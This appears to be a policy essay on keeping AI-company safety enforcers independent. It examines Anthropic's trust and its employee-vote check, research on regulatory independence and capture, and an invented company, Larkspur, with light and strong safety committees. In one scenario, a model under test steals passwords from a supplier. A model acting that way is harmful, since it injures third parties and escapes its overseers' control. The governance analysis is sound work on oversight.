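Another method, in Anthropic's 2026 arrangement, gives employees a say over one of the directors the trust elects. The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Zinner reported from the prospectus that one of the four is a "designated" director, and that the trust needs extra approval for that seat. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee may refuse to approve the trust's choice of designated director, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. A refusal sends the matter to an employee vote.

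| What the trust does | Can the committee refuse? | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Elects any of its other three directors | No | The trust |
| Removes any of those three | No | The trust |
| Elects the designated director | Yes | The employees, if the committee refuses |
| Removes the designated director without cause | Yes | The employees, if the committee refuses |
| Removes the designated director for cause | No | The trust, unless a court finds that there was no cause |

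Employees can't start the process or choose a candidate of their own, and they have no vote if the committee approves the trust's decision. The co-founders can't vote as employees because they don't receive Class E stock.

On a favourable reading, this makes the trust accountable without putting it under the founders' control. The committee can object, but it can't win unless employees, who know the company well, agree. The trust also keeps full control of three seats. If a government or a large investor won over three trustees and they tried to put an ally on the board, the committee and the employees together could keep that person out of the designated seat.

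The critical reading starts from the fact that the check applies to the designated seat, which gives the trust its majority. Without that seat, the trust has three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders elect. Suppose the trust comes to believe that Dario Amodei should no longer be chief executive. If its other three directors agree but the designated director supports him, the vote is four to three in his favour. To replace that director, the trust would need the committee's approval or the employees' votes. In this sense Mowshowitz seems right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, at least on the decisions that matter most to the founders.

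The committee isn't independent of management either. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. KSL reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. She could help decide whether employees get a vote on a director whom the trust wants to appoint to oversee her and her brother.

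凤凰网 also relayed TechCrunch's comparison with OpenAI in 2023, when the staff's loyalty to Altman defeated the board. Anthropic appears to have turned that kind of employee power into a formal rule. An orderly vote is better than a threat by nearly all staff to resign, and it gives the trust a chance to make its case. But the employees would face many of the same pressures, and they may hear management's explanation long before the trust's.

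An empty seat could be as useful to management as a friendly director. If employees rejected the trust's candidate and the seat stayed vacant, the board could split three against three. If the chief executive still had the power to break ties after the listing, the person the board is supposed to oversee would then cast the deciding vote.

The employee vote would also have done nothing about the failures in Hawaii and Pennsylvania. It doesn't let anyone remove a trustee who is overpaid, conflicted or inattentive. The committee can refuse only when the trust acts, so trustees who never challenged the company would never trigger a vote. The vote is therefore a weak way to correct a bad guardian, though it could give management a strong defence against an active one.

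Anthropic could keep this check but improve it. Only directors from outside management would decide whether to refuse the trust's candidate, and the trust would have the right to address employees before they voted. An outside firm would run a secret ballot, and the trust's decision would stand unless at least two-thirds of those voting rejected it. The candidate would take the seat in the meantime, so that delay alone couldn't defeat the trust. A court, rather than the founders or the people they employ, would decide complaints about the trustees' own conduct.

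## Choosing a combination of safeguards

A safeguard against one way of controlling an enforcer adds little while the company has a cheaper way, because the company needs only one and will probably choose the cheapest. Suppose dismissing a safety committee would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, winning over its members with job offers would cost $20 million, and cutting its yearly budget would cost nothing. A strict removal rule might raise the cost of dismissal to $500 million, but the company would cut the budget instead. If the committee also had an endowment, the job offers would become the cheapest option.

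For this reason, some safeguards are much more useful in pairs. A member with a secure five-year term can't do much if the company stops funding the committee's work after one year. Similarly, a committee of five part-time members needs both the right to open the company's records and analysts who work only for the committee to read them, since either is of little use alone.

Research on judges provides some evidence that protections work in combination. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared the formal rules that protect judges with their independence in practice. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked together. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive. Jackson, in *Packages of judicial independence*, treats selection, tenure and removal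 as parts of one "package" and argues that courts also need some form of accountability.

Other combinations compound the risk of entrenchment. The risk is greatest when members choose their own successors, serve long terms and can be removed only for serious misconduct. Relaxing any one of these rules makes it easier to replace bad members. If members choose their own successors but serve for one year, they can at least drop a bad colleague soon. If they serve for ten years but outsiders fill the vacancies, the outsiders can eventually replace them all. If only serious misconduct justifies removal but terms are short, everyone can wait for a bad member's term to end.

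Requiring enforcers to give reasons for their decisions and report on their work offsets some of this danger, because it restores scrutiny without restoring the company's control. When a designer takes away one of the company's ways to correct enforcers, it makes sense to give another to someone who doesn't benefit from compliant enforcers.

### Whether independence on paper produces independent behaviour

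All of this assumes that written rules change what people do. Political scientists have tested the assumption on government regulators, with mixed results.

The largest of these tests, Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), covers 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries, in fields from telecoms to food safety. They scored each agency's formal independence using its legal rules on matters such as terms, dismissal and budgets. To estimate its actual independence from politicians, they looked at turnover among 321 chief executives and at replacements within six months of a change of government. Both measures come from research on central banks.

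Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, once the researchers allowed for differences between countries, but the effect was modest. A typical difference in legal protection (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale where agencies typically differed by 0.8. A typical difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. To make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have had to match Norway's rule of law and also give the regulator some of the strongest legal protection in the sample.

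The result is also fragile. Without the adjustments for country differences, formal and actual independence were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). The effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted new chief executives within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. Long terms of office set by law reduce turnover almost automatically, which could explain part of the link. However, Hanretty and Koop note that few of the rules they scored concern appointment or dismissal.

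Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, looked at behaviour more directly by scoring regulators on signs of outside influence, such as how often staff move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the two sides are in contact, and who influences the budget. He concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared formal and actual independence for 16 regulators and found that formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Sweden's financial regulator had strong formal protection but little independence in practice, while Germany's was more independent than its legal rules would suggest.

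With only sixteen regulators, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the rules don't matter. It is consistent with both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. Real effects may also be hard to see if founders write the strongest rules where they expect the most pressure, because well-protected regulators can then look no more independent than others. Gilardi found that governments gave regulators more formal independence where political uncertainty was high and where fewer parties or institutions could block a change of policy.

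Independent regulators don't necessarily do better work, either. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) studied competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries from 2005 to 2014, using ratings that a specialist publication compiled partly from a survey of lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities. Authorities with more formal independence did receive higher ratings, as did those with more staff. Duties to report to politicians did not improve ratings and may have lowered them. These were mostly routine duties to submit plans, budgets and annual reports, so the finding doesn't count against requiring specific facts and reasons.

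By contrast, LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) describes an analysis in which the independence of competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. So many other factors affect those outcomes that a useful effect could easily go undetected. In *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, Jordana and Rosas (2014) studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depended largely on the political context.

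These studies mostly measure independence from politicians, whereas an AI company's enforcer mainly needs independence from the company. They still suggest that designers should expect good rules to help moderately and should also consider the conditions in which the rules operate. For an AI company, the equivalent of a strong rule of law would be courts that enforce the governing documents quickly and managers who are used to obeying them. Contact with other enforcers may help too. In Maggetti's research, the regulators most independent of industry were those most active in European networks, where they could find expertise and allies outside the companies they regulated. Members of Anthropic's and OpenAI's oversight bodies could meet regularly for the same reason, provided they did not share commercial secrets.

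Founders can also change their minds. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) reports that national politicians in Europe created independent regulators and later politicised them. Rules that the company can amend alone are therefore a weak foundation for the other safeguards.

An independent body can still fail at its task. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent both formally and in practice and had more than 2,500 employees, yet failed to prevent the financial crisis. In *Independence and Institutional Design*, Conti-Brown warns that people tend to expect more from independence than the original design can deliver.

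### When the company has already captured the enforcer

Good design works best before anyone has captured the enforcer. Bagley admired Barkow's proposals for protecting agencies but thought they did little for an agency that industry had already captured. Congress could redesign such an agency, but few voters would notice, and the companies that benefited from the capture would fight the change.

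Strong safeguards could make things worse at an AI company. If three of a committee's five members already do what management wants, longer terms, an endowment and a rule allowing removal only for cause would protect those three. The designer should first find out whether the members are independent, replace any who aren't, and only then make members hard to remove.

Captured members may find it hard to recognize their own capture, since they may sincerely think they are doing a good job. Bagley proposed a separate government body to investigate agencies for signs of capture. Existing watchdogs did not fill this role, because Congress's own investigators usually acted at the request of its committees, whose members might be part of the problem, and inspectors general concentrated on fraud and waste. The new body would examine contacts with industry, promises of future jobs and patterns of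 enforcement. It would also ask career staff whether their superiors had overruled them to please the companies. It would publish its findings but have no power to run the agency.

Bagley thought the investigating body's reports might be ignored on their own, so he suggested requiring Congress to hold hearings on them and the executive branch to reply. If that failed, the body's proposals could take effect automatically unless Congress objected, though he thought it too early to go that far. He worried that investigators who look only for capture may see it everywhere, and that agencies might then avoid useful conversations with industry. He was less worried that companies would capture the investigators, because the body would cover so many industries that no single one could dominate it.

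That last reassurance is weaker for AI, where there are only a few leading companies. A reviewer who examined only one company's enforcer could gradually become friendly with both the enforcer and the company. A single reviewer for the enforcers of several AI companies, funded from outside those companies, would be safer. Every two years, the reviewer could compare a committee's votes with its staff's advice, check which jobs former members had taken, and interview employees whose warnings the committee had received. The committee would have to respond publicly to the reviewer's report. An attorney general or a court could use the report as evidence, but the company couldn't use it to dismiss anyone.

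### One company with two possible committees

Larkspur, an invented company that develops large AI models, shows how the safeguards work together. Its five-member safety committee can halt a release with at least three votes, and its board fills vacancies on the committee. The rest depends on which of two designs the company has adopted.

| | Light insulation | Strong insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | One year, renewable by the board, all ending on 30 June | Single five-year terms, one ending each 30 June |
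| Early removal | The board may dismiss a member at any time | Only a court can remove a member, and only for listed causes |
| Money | A yearly grant from Larkspur | An endowment with no Larkspur shares |
| Staff | Two Larkspur employees on loan | Eight people of its own, who can read records and interview employees |
| Reasons for decisions | Private | Public within 14 days |
| Court review of decisions | None | A ruling on the committee's reasons within 60 days of a complaint |

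### Investors press for an unsafe release

On 1 March, Larkspur's new model fails a test because users can easily persuade it to help with cyberattacks. Investors have offered the company $10 billion if the model is on sale by 1 April.

The lightly insulated committee asks its two borrowed employees for advice. The employees' manager is running the launch, and they describe the failure as rare. If the members accept that description, the model goes on sale on time without anyone threatening them. If three members object, they can halt the release that day. The board could dismiss them at once, but that would attract attention, so it is more likely to wait until 30 June and not renew their terms. Their replacements could lift the halt in early July, about three months after the planned launch. The investors' offer may have expired by then, so even a weak committee can defeat an urgent plan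 if its members are willing to lose their seats.

The strongly insulated committee has its own staff repeat the test, which takes two weeks. It halts the release on 15 March and publishes its reasons by 29 March. Larkspur complains to the court on 1 April. The court rules by the end of May that the committee considered the evidence properly, and the halt continues.

How long the halt lasts depends on the vote. If all five members supported it, the board has to replace three of them to lift it, which it can't do until 30 June two years later. If the vote was three to two and one of the three leaves this June, a single compliant replacement is enough to lift the halt in July. The stronger committee would then have lasted no longer than the weaker one, despite its endowment and staff. To prevent this, Larkspur needs to have someone other than its own board fill vacancies.

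### Executives withhold a serious incident

On 1 September, a model under test steals passwords from one of Larkspur's suppliers. The executives responsible call it a routine fault and don't tell the committee.

With light insulation, the committee probably learns of the theft when the supplier or a journalist reveals it. Hugging Face went public within weeks of its attack, but another victim might take much longer. Larkspur's borrowed employees may hear something sooner, but they have to return to the managers they would be exposing. Once the members know, they can halt the next release in protest, but they still have to rely for the facts on the people who hid them.

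The stronger committee's staff read the company's incident log every week. If an engineer recorded the theft, the staff will find it by 8 September and can interview the people involved over the next few days. The committee could then halt any release that uses the same model before the end of the month. If the executives kept the theft out of the log, the staff must rely on an employee coming forward, which could take months or never happen.

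Secure terms and an endowment matter after the incident is discovered, when members decide how hard to press the executives, but they don't help anyone discover it. Larkspur could therefore fix most of this weakness in the lighter design by adding two independent analysts and a right to see records. The analysts would cost about $1 million a year, and committee members would be no harder to replace.

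### The committee blocks a sound decision

On 10 January, Larkspur wants to release an update that closes a security hole that criminals are already exploiting. The committee blocks it because an analyst has mistaken the old model's test results for the new one's.

Light insulation works best here. Larkspur's engineers explain the mistake the next day, and the members probably change their minds. If they refuse, the board can replace them and have the update out within a week or two. But the board could treat a correct decision the same way. Because the committee's reasons are private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the board had corrected an error or removed an obstacle.

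Under strong insulation, Larkspur can also explain the mistake the next day, and sensible members will listen. If they don't, the committee must publish its reasons by 24 January, and an outside researcher may notice the error. A court can order the committee to reconsider, but even if Larkspur complains as soon as the reasons appear, the order may not come until late March. By then, criminals would have had more than two months to use the security hole. After reconsidering, the committee could also make the same decision again with a better explanation.

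The outcome is different if the block was dishonest. Suppose one member secretly advises a competitor and persuaded two colleagues to vote with her. If someone discovers this, a court can suspend her for hiding a conflict of interest. The other four members then vote again, and if they split two against two, the halt ends because it no longer has three votes. The hardest case is when three honest members are far too cautious but write careful reasons. A court should uphold their decision, so Larkspur may have to wait for their terms to end.

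Two changes would make the strong design much less dangerous. A halt could end after 30 days unless a second enforcer agreed to extend it, and a judge could hear disputes over urgent security fixes within a week. Neither change would let Larkspur choose its own judge or dismiss a member.

| Event | Light insulation | Strong insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investors press for an unsafe release | The committee can halt it, but the board can reverse the halt by early July | A unanimous halt can last more than two years, a narrow one perhaps only until July |
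| Executives hide an incident | The committee may wait for an outsider to reveal it | Staff find it within a week if somebody recorded it |
| The committee wrongly blocks an update | The board can correct it in a week or two | Days if members admit the mistake, more than two months if a court has to act, and possibly years if careful members are merely too cautious |

Under the lighter design, the board can replace the committee, so mistakes are corrected quickly but investors can also get their way. Larkspur would do better to start with the strong design, shorten the terms to three or four years, let outsiders fill vacancies and put a time limit on halts. If it would accept only a few changes to the lighter design, the first should be published reasons and independent staff with access to records. These would help with hidden incidents and honest mistakes but do less to protect committee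 members who oppose the company's investors.

### The safeguards compared

The best companion for a safeguard is usually a rule that deals with the problem it creates or leaves open.

| Safeguard | Route to capture it closes | Entrenchment cost | Best companion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed term | The threat of not being renewed | A poor member stays until the term ends | Terms of three or four years |
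| Staggered terms | Sudden replacement of a majority | A captured majority also lasts longer | Outsiders fill the vacancies |
| For-cause removal | The threat of dismissal | High, because bad judgment is rarely a cause | A court decides, and the member stays in office if the company brings the case |
| Endowment | Budget cuts | Members can do little and keep the money | A court can move the money to a new enforcer, but never back to the company |
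| Ban on financial stakes, with a cooling-off period | Personal gain and job offers | Very low, though fewer people may want the seat | Public declarations of outside interests |
| Independent staff | Dependence on the company for information | Low, though staff may seek more work for themselves | A right to read records and interview employees |
| Published reasons and reports | A shared outlook, by exposing one-sided mistakes | None, since they make errors easier to correct | A court or official with power to act on them |
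| Overlapping enforcers | Reliance on a single body that the company might capture | Low, but more wrongful blocks | Different appointers and sources of information, and two enforcers' consent for long halts |
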